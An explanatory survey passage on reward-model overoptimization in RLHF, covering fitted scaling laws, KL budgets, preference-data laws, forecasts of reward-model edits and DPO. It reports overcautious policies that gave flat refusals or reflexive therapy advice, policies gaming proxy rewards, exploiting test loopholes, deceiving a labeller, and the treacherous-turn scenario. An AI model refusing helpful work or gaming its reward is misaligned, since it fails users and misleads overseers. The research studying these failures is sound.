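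The clearest case of overoptimization among the chat assistants arose by accident. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers traced this to an imbalance between harmlessness and helpfulness. A flat refusal scores very well on harmlessness and is easier to learn than being helpful. These policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

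The team's data collection worsened the policy's tendency to sacrifice helpfulness for harmlessness. Crowdworkers testing for harm had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model had few examples of a thoughtful response to a bad request. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem. This resembles the prediction that a machine will sacrifice what its proxy leaves out, except that the reward here did count helpfulness, and harmlessness was easier for the policy to improve.

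### Substitutes for human judges

Some later work on the same Reddit summaries replaced the labellers with models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick the winners and included a human study to justify the substitution. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a gold reward model trained on both the Reddit comparisons and Anthropic's comparisons. That model predicted 75.2% of the preferences in validation data. Two labellers agreed with each other about as often in the original Reddit data, but the model may be less accurate on the strange text that a heavily optimized policy produces.

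## A synthetic judge and the fitted curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of labellers, which let them measure enough points to fit an equation to a whole curve. They found one simple equation for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning. In both, gold reward rises and then falls. Several later studies copy their design.

### From gold labels to proxy rewards

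The prompts covered a broad range of language tasks and came from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow written instructions. Each policy started as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model.

The policy generated two answers to the same prompt, and the gold model scored both. The team recorded the higher-scoring answer as preferred, however small the margin. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held back a tenth for validation, and trained the proxies on the rest. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than chance, so they left them out.

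The team shifted every model's scores afterwards so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that the optimized answers average one standard deviation above the initial policy's. The proxies needed a further correction, because labels that ignore the size of the margin lead to overconfident scores. The team rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's confidence on the validation set. This changes the measured gap between proxy and gold scores, but not which answers best-of-n selects or the gold scores of those answers.

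The best-of-n estimates used the same pool of answers for every value of n. Suppose a pool holds N answers, ranked from worst to best by proxy score. The answer at rank i is the best of a randomly chosen group of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives the expected gold reward. With three answers and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. This method takes less computation and is less noisy than drawing new answers for each n, but neighbouring points on the curve share most of their data.

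### The two equations

The equations use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and initial policies. If R is the gold reward, then

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the method, so their values cannot be compared between the two equations. The second equation has the natural logarithm of d inside the bracket, though some web pages misstate it. In both equations, a·d is the gain that optimization would bring without overoptimization, and the term with b is the loss subtracted from that gain. For best-of-n, the loss is proportional to d², which is the KL divergence, while for reinforcement learning it grows more slowly, as d·log d.

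The square root has a mathematical basis. Bai and colleagues had explained why reward should grow in proportion to d while the policy has changed only a little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in gold reward that holds at any distance if gold scores are normally distributed. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, where K is the KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1, no policy can gain more than about 1.41·d, however good its proxy.

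The reinforcement learning equation exceeds this ceiling close to the starting point, because −log d grows without limit as d approaches zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, it exceeds the ceiling at any KL divergence below about 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their equation probably fails there. They tried log(1 + d), which stays finite at zero, but it extrapolated substantially worse to larger distances. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d, which added a third coefficient, the exponent γ. The best fits had a very small γ. When γ is small, (d^γ − 1)/γ is almost equal to log d, so the power law gave nearly the same curve as the equation they kept.

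### A prediction made in advance

The team chose the best-of-n equation after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the equation fitted to the earlier range predicted the new gold scores well. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the team couldn't have chosen the form of the equation to suit the new points.

Although n increases sixtyfold in the test, the KL divergence rises only from about 6 to 10 nats, and d from 2.4 to 3.2, an increase of only 30%. For reinforcement learning, the team fitted the equation to the early part of each run and compared it with the later part. This check is weaker because they had already seen the later results when they chose the equation.

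Proxy scores were harder to fit. For best-of-n, they looked almost straight when plotted against d, but a straight line fitted badly, and the team's fitted curves underestimated the scores at larger distances. This is inconvenient because a developer without a gold model sees only the proxy score.

### Where the curves turn

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). (A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the location of the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and the gain there is b times that distance.

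The gain falls back to zero where the bracket in the equation equals zero. For best-of-n this happens at d = a/b, twice the distance to the peak. For reinforcement learning it happens at d = e^(a/b), which is e (about 2.72) times the distance to the peak. Since the KL divergence is d², the gain disappears at 4 times the KL at the peak for best-of-n and e² (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning.

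These ratios hold for any values of a and b. If x is the distance divided by the distance to the peak, the fraction of the peak gain that remains is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| KL as a multiple of peak KL | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
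| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |
| 16 | −800% | −155% |

If the equations are right, a developer who misjudges the turning point by a factor of two in KL loses little. Stopping far too late does much more harm than stopping far too early, because stopping early can at most lose the gain that was available.

With the invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.2, gold reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt. At 12.5 nats, or about 730,000 draws, the reward is still 1.04. It returns to zero at 25 nats, which takes about 2 × 10^11 draws. With a proxy like this one, best-of-n sampling would never lose the whole gain in practice, because that would take too many draws. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, so the decline after the peak matters more there.

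If extrapolated, both equations give gold scores that fall without limit. At 100 nats, the best-of-n policy in the example would be 10 standard deviations worse than the initial policy. Real scores have a floor, because there are only finitely many answers of a given maximum length and one of them has the lowest gold score. The equations must therefore become inaccurate at some point, and a best-of-n experiment that ends at 10 nats cannot show where, so the equations are consistent with a severe loss but don't establish that one would occur.

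There is more reason to expect a single peak than the exact formula. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the average true reward from best-of-n has at most one turning point, whether plotted against n or the KL divergence. Under those conditions, the turning point can also be a trough, where true reward falls first and then recovers.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

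With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, overoptimization was less severe with larger proxies. For best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for proxies of every size, and b fell as the proxy grew. Researchers can therefore measure a few small proxies and estimate how high gold reward will peak with a larger one.

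Small changes in b matter more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n because the turning point depends on b exponentially. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, again invented values, the peak lies at 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. If a better proxy lowers b by an eighth, to 0.35, the peak moves to 41 nats and the gain rises to 2.2. The same proportional change in the best-of-n equation would raise the peak KL by only 31%. A modest error in b therefore produces a large error in the turning point, which makes it difficult to estimate a safe amount of reinforcement learning from fitted coefficients.

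The team also varied the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000, proxies of every size stayed close to chance on the validation set, and optimizing against them barely raised gold reward. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and larger proxies generally improved faster. The team was surprised that larger proxies did not pass the threshold with much less data than small ones. This finding contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, and the team warned that it might be peculiar to this setup.

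Training the proxy on more comparisons lowered its validation loss much more than repeating the same ones. A proxy that guesses at random has a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The extra passes did not change the gold reward. The team could not cleanly describe how the coefficients varied with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues later provided an explicit law for data.

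Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached it through size or through data. Their results at n = 1,000 gave this weak support, but later work suggests that it is not a general rule. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language-model judges that state which of two stories is better. One judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of validation pairs partway through its own training and on 82.3% at the end. Training with the earlier, less accurate version produced the better policy. Validation pairs come from a fixed set of stories, whereas a policy under training keeps producing new ones.

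### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy finds a proxy's errors sooner, as the claim that stronger optimizers do worse would suggest. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both policies. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

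The larger policy also had a lower KL divergence from its starting point than the smaller one after the same number of training steps. The team tentatively suggested that RLHF can be seen as reweighting the answers the initial policy already gives. A larger model may start with a more accurate picture of how people answer without being any better at finding what the reward model overrates.

This is evidence against one version of the claim, but it compares only two sizes a factor of five apart, and neither policy was large even in 2022. Two later experiments extend the range, and their results disagree. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak model graded the answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions. Larger policies earned higher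 scores from the panel, while the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier with some judges but not with others. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. The policy with 4 billion peaked around step 320, and the one with 8 billion around step 130, although the largest also reached the highest peak. When the judge gave its choice directly, larger policies did better. The number of steps doesn't measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point, so the larger policies may have peaked early because they changed faster. Even so, a developer who trains every model for the same number of steps would train the largest one past its peak.

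### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the initial policy already gives, whereas each reinforcement learning update builds on the last. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which helps explain why reinforcement learning uses so much more of it than best-of-n. OpenAI described the difference as "not all nats are equal" and reported that, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could usually reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

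The proxy score is a fairer basis for comparing the two methods because both maximize it. Plotted against it, their gold-reward curves look much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first gets less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy score, but it peaks higher. If reinforcement learning counts as the stronger optimizer, this is another result that the claim about stronger optimizers would not predict. The claim still holds in a narrower sense, because more optimization by either method eventually lowers gold reward.

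The KL penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping did, but it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that the penalized and unpenalized runs must have produced different policies that happened to get the same gold reward. Gao, posting as leogao, had no firm explanation but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that something odd happens during the extra steps.

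The same reader argued that the equivalence should disappear as the proxy improves. A nearly perfect proxy gives almost the same scores as the gold model, so a method that gets more proxy reward per nat must also get more gold reward. Gao added that the result held on other tasks but not always under other training settings, and that he trusted it less than the rest of the paper. The result does not show that KL penalties are useless in general.

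### What a and b might measure

Gao and colleagues linked the two coefficients to the variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant had described. They started with regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for quality also selects for noise. Because proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, they interpreted the difference between the proxy's slope and the coefficient a as the regressional part of the shortfall.

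Independent, normally distributed noise can't make gold reward fall, so the decline needs another cause. The team attributed b mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimized answers leave the range where the proxy is reliable. In other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, for example, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. A proxy could learn to treat length as a sign of quality from data in which longer answers are usually better. On this reading, b falls smoothly as proxies grow because larger proxies are steadily more robust, and retraining the proxy on fresh labels should reduce the loss from b without changing the regressional part.

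The experiments did not test this interpretation separately. The team acknowledged that noise with a different distribution could also cause a decline. Another reader in the online discussion doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly into two terms. Gao replied that simple independent noise can be separated out and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". The interpretation also relies on the slope of the proxy score, the part of the data that the team could not fit well.

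The equations do not account for adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to do this, and they warned that the laws may break down once models can, possibly through phase changes that interrupt the trends. A smooth curve for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters is therefore poor evidence about a system that can work out how its grader behaves.

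### How gradual is the fall?

The published curves look gentle partly because of the choice of axis. The best-of-n curve falls more and more steeply after its peak when plotted against d, but approaches a straight line that drops by b per nat when plotted against the KL divergence. In the example with b = 0.2, each additional nat lowers gold reward by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and each doubling of the number of draws lowers it by at most about 0.14. The fall would be almost invisible if plotted against n itself, since gold reward drops by only 0.21 between 1,400 and 730,000 draws.

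The shape of the reinforcement learning curve depends even more on the axis. The curve's fall keeps accelerating when plotted against d, but when plotted against the KL divergence, it is fastest at the point where the whole gain has been lost and then slows. Both plots are correct, but d is probably more useful for deciding when to stop a training run, because without a penalty it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The choice of axis affects how steep the decline looks but not whether it is continuous, because no smooth change of axis can turn a jump into a slope.

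The smooth best-of-n curves are weak evidence about whether proxies fail suddenly, because best-of-n was unlikely to show a jump either way. In Garrabrant's example of a proxy whose top score is worthless, the average declined smoothly even though the proxy failed abruptly.

Reinforcement learning is a better test for sudden collapse, because a policy can shift most of its probability onto a new kind of answer within relatively few updates. Gold reward declined smoothly there too. PPO limits the size of each update, and each point is an average over many prompts. Both could smooth the curve, but a general collapse at some distance from the initial policy should still have produced a sharp bend. The team found no such bend in the range it measured.

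Gold scores on individual prompts change far less smoothly than the averages. The paper follows one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", through best-of-n selection with the 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the selected answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Gold reward on this prompt rose, fell and rose again, changing abruptly each time a new answer scored highest on the proxy.

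### Can a reward model stand in for people?

The riddle also shows a weakness in the gold model, which scored the pothole above the standard answer, the sponge. The pothole was therefore the better reply by the experiment's definition.

In the online discussion, leogao listed three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar answers, it fits its training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people intended. The experiment covers the first two but not the third, which he thought might well contain most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. The paper gives the example of a simulated robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Deceiving the labeller in this way can't count as a failure when a gold model is the judge, because whatever the judge scores highly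 is good by definition.

Gold labels are also much more consistent than human ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses the same kind of synthetic setup, lists this among its limitations. In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator of human feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about which of two answers was better 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). But using GPT-4 as the only judge gave qualitatively different results from human labels, especially on overoptimization. To reproduce the human pattern, they had to simulate 13 different annotators and flip a quarter of the labels at random.

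*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) ran into the same difficulty when repeating the 2022 experiments with openly available models. Its policies and proxies came from the Pythia family, and the gold model was AlpacaFarm's reward model, trained on human preferences. The trends for proxy size and data matched the originals, which is good evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to GPT-3. But the decline under best-of-n was hard to see within the range of n that the team could practically test, so they added 25% label noise to make it visible.

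Both results suggest that error-free labels delay or soften overoptimization. Gao and colleagues used such labels throughout, after randomly sampled ones gave noisier results. A proxy of the same size trained on the same number of human comparisons would probably reach its turning point earlier than their curves indicate.

The shared architecture of the proxy and gold models may also hide some overoptimization, because errors common to both never appear as a fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues named the correlation between reward models as a reason their setup might not reflect real use, though they saw visually similar curves with WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web. Aouad and colleagues reduced the problem by using a 70-billion-parameter gold model from a different family than their proxies.

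Raychev and colleagues used only Qwen3 models, and their checks show that a gold score can miss problems. In one pairing of policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated point opened with the same line, yet the gold model rated them highly. In seven of eight matched comparisons, it also rated policies trained by judges that answered directly above those trained by judges that reasoned first. When the researchers gave 80 pairs of stories from two of those comparisons to a different and much larger model, it preferred the story from the direct-answer judge's policy in only 42. That model is also from the Qwen3 family, and no person has rated the stories.

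## Predicting the turning point from the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients a and b depend on the number of comparisons, which developers have to pay for. In 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed a single law that covers both data and optimization. Let M be the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and let K be the KL budget, the largest divergence from the initial policy that a developer allows. The best achievable gain in gold reward then grows roughly in proportion to

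√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the KL budget for optimization and the number of comparisons limits the gain, so increasing only the other does not help.

### Two limits on the gain

The law comes from a deliberately simple model. Every possible answer has its own gold reward, and these rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs of answers, chosen before anyone knows the rewards or the prompt. The initial policy picks among the relevant answers without regard to their reward, so it earns the average. (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives catastrophic outcomes from a similar model.)

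The KL budget sets the first limit, which is the ceiling from the previous section. With a budget of K nats, a policy can gain at most σ√(2K), even if its proxy is perfect.

The amount of preference data sets the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so a policy that picks an uncompared answer earns the average. To do better, it must pick a relevant answer that labellers compared, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even if the policy had the exact gold reward of each one, which is more than comparisons reveal, it could only pick the best. The best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average. The proof replaces m with 1 + 2pM, where the extra 1 accounts for the option of picking an uncompared answer.

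A policy has to respect both limits, so

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

This argument does not depend on how researchers turn comparisons into scores, so within the model, no method of fitting the proxy can exceed the bound.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to it. They use M comparisons to fully rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, so 300,000 comparisons cover 774 answers. The policy draws up to e^K relevant answers and keeps the highest-ranked, much as in best-of-n sampling. Its gain approaches σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))) for large budgets. Random label errors change the constant at finite sizes but not the form, because each answer is compared many times and its share of wins stabilizes.

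The paper puts the two bounds within a factor of √2 of each other, which is right when p is close to 1 or the dataset is enormous. But with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the two formulas differ by a factor of 2.1 when the amount of data is the limiting factor. The theory therefore predicts the law's functional form better than its magnitude.

### What more comparisons buy

The logarithm and the square root each cause diminishing returns to data. The last two columns below give the upper limit on the gain, in standard deviations of gold reward, when the KL budget is large.

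| Comparisons M | log M | √log M | Limit, p = 1 | Limit, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 2.53 | 3.77 | 2.26 |
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 4.17 | 2.87 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 3.21 | 4.69 | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 3.55 | 5.16 | 4.17 |
| 3,000,000 | 14.9 | 3.86 | 5.59 | 4.69 |

Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by 0.34. If gold reward follows the law, those 270,000 comparisons bring a third of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons but account for 90% of the labelling cost. The first 2,400 comparisons added to the initial 600 bring 29% of the improvement.

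As a practical rule, the KL budget K should grow like log(pM). Aouad and colleagues argue that slower growth wastes information in the comparisons, while faster growth risks overoptimization. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can increase by 2.3 nats. For best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence is about log n − 1, the number of draws should therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

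The rule gives the rate at which the turning point grows with the amount of preference data, but not its starting level, because nobody knows p for a real reward model. At 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 8.0 nats if p = 0.01. For best-of-n, these values correspond to about 820,000 and 8,200 draws per prompt. A developer has to measure the turning point once before using the rule to predict how far it will move.

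For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a way to measure the turning point. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and finds the n at which average true reward stops rising. The paper proves that, under its conditions, the curve has at most one turning point, which makes the search easy. But HedgeTune needs true scores, which are expensive to collect.

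### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with synthetic labels, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, they sampled 600 answers from a fixed policy and paired them to make 300 comparisons. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest all 1,000. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of adding comparisons on the same prompts. The amount of training also grew with the dataset, from one update to 500, because they made a single pass through the data with 600 comparisons per update.

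The evaluation used 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, or about a million answers. For each proxy, the team recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. They also tried exponential reweighting, which weights each answer exponentially by its proxy score to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy or have people judge the answers.

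They then fitted a + b·f(M), with several choices of f, to ten proxies in each setting. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy under best-of-n, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so the gains from more data shrink much faster than a square root would predict.

Plain log M comes much closer to matching the square root of log M. It accounted for 99.0% in the same setting, and for slightly more than the square root of log M (95.4% against 95.1%) when the labels were noisy, with 33.6% of them differing from the gold model's choice. The table gives results for exponential reweighting. A small p-value in the last column means that the square root of log M predicted significantly better than log M, after a correction for multiple tests.

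| Proxy parameters | Labels | Variation explained by √log M | p-value against log M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 99.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 94.7% | 0.71 |
| 1.7 billion | exact | 98.9% | below 0.05 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 95.3% | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | exact | 97.0% | 0.002 |

The data thus favour the square root only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. They do not distinguish the two forms for the smallest proxy with either kind of label, or for the middle proxy with noisy labels. This is unsurprising, because if the two curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ in between by more than about 4% of the total rise.

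The choice between the square root of log M and log M hardly matters for planning. Extrapolating to 300 million comparisons gives 1.8 times the rise already measured with the square root, and 2.1 times with log M. The choice matters more for the theory, because the best of m draws grows like the square root of log m for a normal distribution, which has a thin upper tail, and like log m for an exponential distribution. Gold scores in the experiment were not exactly normal, and had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that the team examined.

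The test is an imperfect check on the theorem for two reasons. First, none of the test answers had been part of a comparison, so the theorem, read literally, predicts no gain. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, which the theorem's model represents only through p. Second, the fits describe the maximum gold reward, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they do not directly test the rule that K should grow like log M.

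### A plateau instead of a fall

The theorem sets an upper bound on the gain any policy could achieve. This bound levels off once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM) but never falls, so the theorem does not explain why the 2022 curves turn down.

The proxy in the proof gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and an answer that nobody compared gets the average score. With such a proxy, any policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, so raising one raises the other and overoptimization cannot occur. Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy for the optimizer's curse, and the proof applies it with full knowledge of how noisy each estimate is. A network trained with the pairwise logistic loss has no such guarantee and can score an unfamiliar answer far above what the evidence supports.

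In the theoretical model, raising the KL budget above the limit brings no further improvement but does no harm. With a real reward model it can do harm, and how much depends on errors that the theorem doesn't cover. The law predicts how much improvement a set of comparisons can support, but not how steeply gold reward falls if a developer exceeds the limit.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

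Besides collecting more comparisons, developers can edit a reward model when they notice unwanted behavior, for instance by penalizing length. They usually find out whether the edit worked only after another training run. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the result beforehand.

Their method extends the argument about small policy changes that Bai and colleagues used to explain the square root of the KL divergence. If training makes each answer more probable in proportion to its score, the average of any feature, such as length, changes in proportion to that feature's covariance with the score. Replacing the reward model changes the movement by

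κ · Cov(feature, new score − old score)

The covariance is taken among answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts, and κ measures how far training moves the policy. If half the answers to a prompt contain a list, and the new reward model favours those answers by 0.4 points more than the old one did, the covariance is 0.1. If only 2% of the answers contain a list, the covariance is 0.008, so the same change to the reward model has much less initial effect. Computing the forecast requires samples from the current policy and scores from both reward models, but no training.

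Wang and colleagues compared this with a more obvious method, which deletes a feature from an answer and records how much the score drops. Adding up the drops for individual features works poorly when the features interact. Removing headers and bold type lowered an answer's proxy reward by 0.17 standard deviations and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, but removing all three lowered it by 0.49.

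The experiments used a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a proxy trained on 3,000 comparisons, both from an earlier project. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), the paper from that project, found that policies learn whatever their reward model rewards but cannot verify, such as invented specifics. For the new study, the team retrained the proxy in eight versions that raised or lowered the reward for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth version left these rewards unchanged. The team fixed its forecasts, then continued training from six starting policies against each version, for a total of 54 runs.

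In two of the eight versions, answers grew so long that 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit, and the team excluded both versions under a rule set in advance. In the other six, the covariance forecast got the direction right in all 20 cases where it gave the same sign for every starting policy. It explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps, against 50% for the deletion method. Most of the difference came from length, which nobody can delete cleanly. With the two excluded versions added back, the covariance forecast explains 83% and the deletion method 15%, so the exclusion did not favor the covariance forecast.

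The forecast also worked for ordinary upgrades, in which a reward model trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons replaced the original. It explained 66% of the change using the κ from the earlier runs. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank most with the model trained on 80,000 comparisons, as forecast.

### Where the forecasts failed

The same formula can forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward if stronger reward models supply gold scores for the sampled answers. Over steps 20 to 30, its ranking of the six edits by their effect on the gap had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The observed ranking also reversed, so a short trial run would have misled a developer just as badly. The reversal recurred when the team equalized the spread of rewards and when they switched to another training algorithm, but not with the ordinary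 upgrades.

Edits that lowered the reward for headers caused much of the prediction error. Policies trained with these edits removed two to three times as many headers as forecast and moved farther from their starting points. In a follow-up that raised and lowered the header reward by equal amounts, policies again moved farther when the reward was lowered. But the policies that moved farther did not lose correspondingly more gold reward, contrary to one of the team's main hypotheses.

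Weakening the KL penalty had a smaller effect than theory predicts. At the theoretical optimum, a small edit should shift the policy four times as far when the penalty weight is four times smaller. When Wang and colleagues cut the weight from 0.01 to 0.0025, the eventual change in formatting grew only by a factor of 1.9. Formatting initially changed at about the same speed at every weight.

One group of runs looks like a delayed collapse. With a penalty weight of 0.00125 and a lower reward for formatting, formatting changed little for about 150 steps. The policy then quickly stopped using it, while its answers lengthened until every one hit the limit. Gold reward ended 0.48 standard deviations below that of matching runs with the unedited reward. In related runs with stronger penalties, the team recomputed the covariance at step 400. It had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another,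 so the initial forecast no longer described the pressure on the policy. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation during training, but they cannot yet predict how the covariance will change.

### Is there a warning?

Some breaking points now look predictable, even where the change is fast, although Maier, Maier and David claimed that nobody can locate the breaking point before optimization reaches it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast when a policy trained on programming problems would start exploiting a loophole in at least half of its attempts. The reward came from automated tests, not a learned reward model. They fitted a simulator to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict runs with a 4-billion-parameter one, under eight training plans. The typical error in the onset step was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five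 actual runs of the same plan. The policy's rate of exploiting the loophole before training did not determine when the exploit would take over.

Warning signs can also appear during a training run. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a probe of the partly trained policy predicted later exploitation while exploitation was still rare. Sustained exploitation began within about 20 steps when the probe read 0.55, and after more than 60 steps when it read 0.15.

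These results count against the claim that failure always comes without warning, but only for failures that someone can already recognize. Deng and colleagues had a detector for the loophole and reference runs in which policies had exploited it. Wang and colleagues needed gold scores to forecast the gap. Neither kind of evidence would be available in Bostrom's treacherous turn, because the record before the turn contains only improvement. A simulator fitted to that record would have no failures to learn from.

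## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

If overoptimization were caused by using a separate reward model, training without one should prevent it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it possible to test this because it trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It became popular because it is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the method, already considers whether a slight drop in one of its own results was a case of overoptimization.

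### The policy as its own reward model

DPO starts from the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the initial policy:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical for a language model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

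r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the pairwise logistic loss leaves

loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − β log( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ) ) ]

where a is again the preferred answer and b the rejected one. Researchers call β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) the implicit reward. Training raises it for preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs that it currently ranks the wrong way round.

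A smaller β still lets the policy move farther. The implicit reward predicts that 88% of people prefer one answer to another when the first answer's reward is two points higher. To create that gap, training must increase the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by a factor of e^(2/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.5 and 485 million at β = 0.1.

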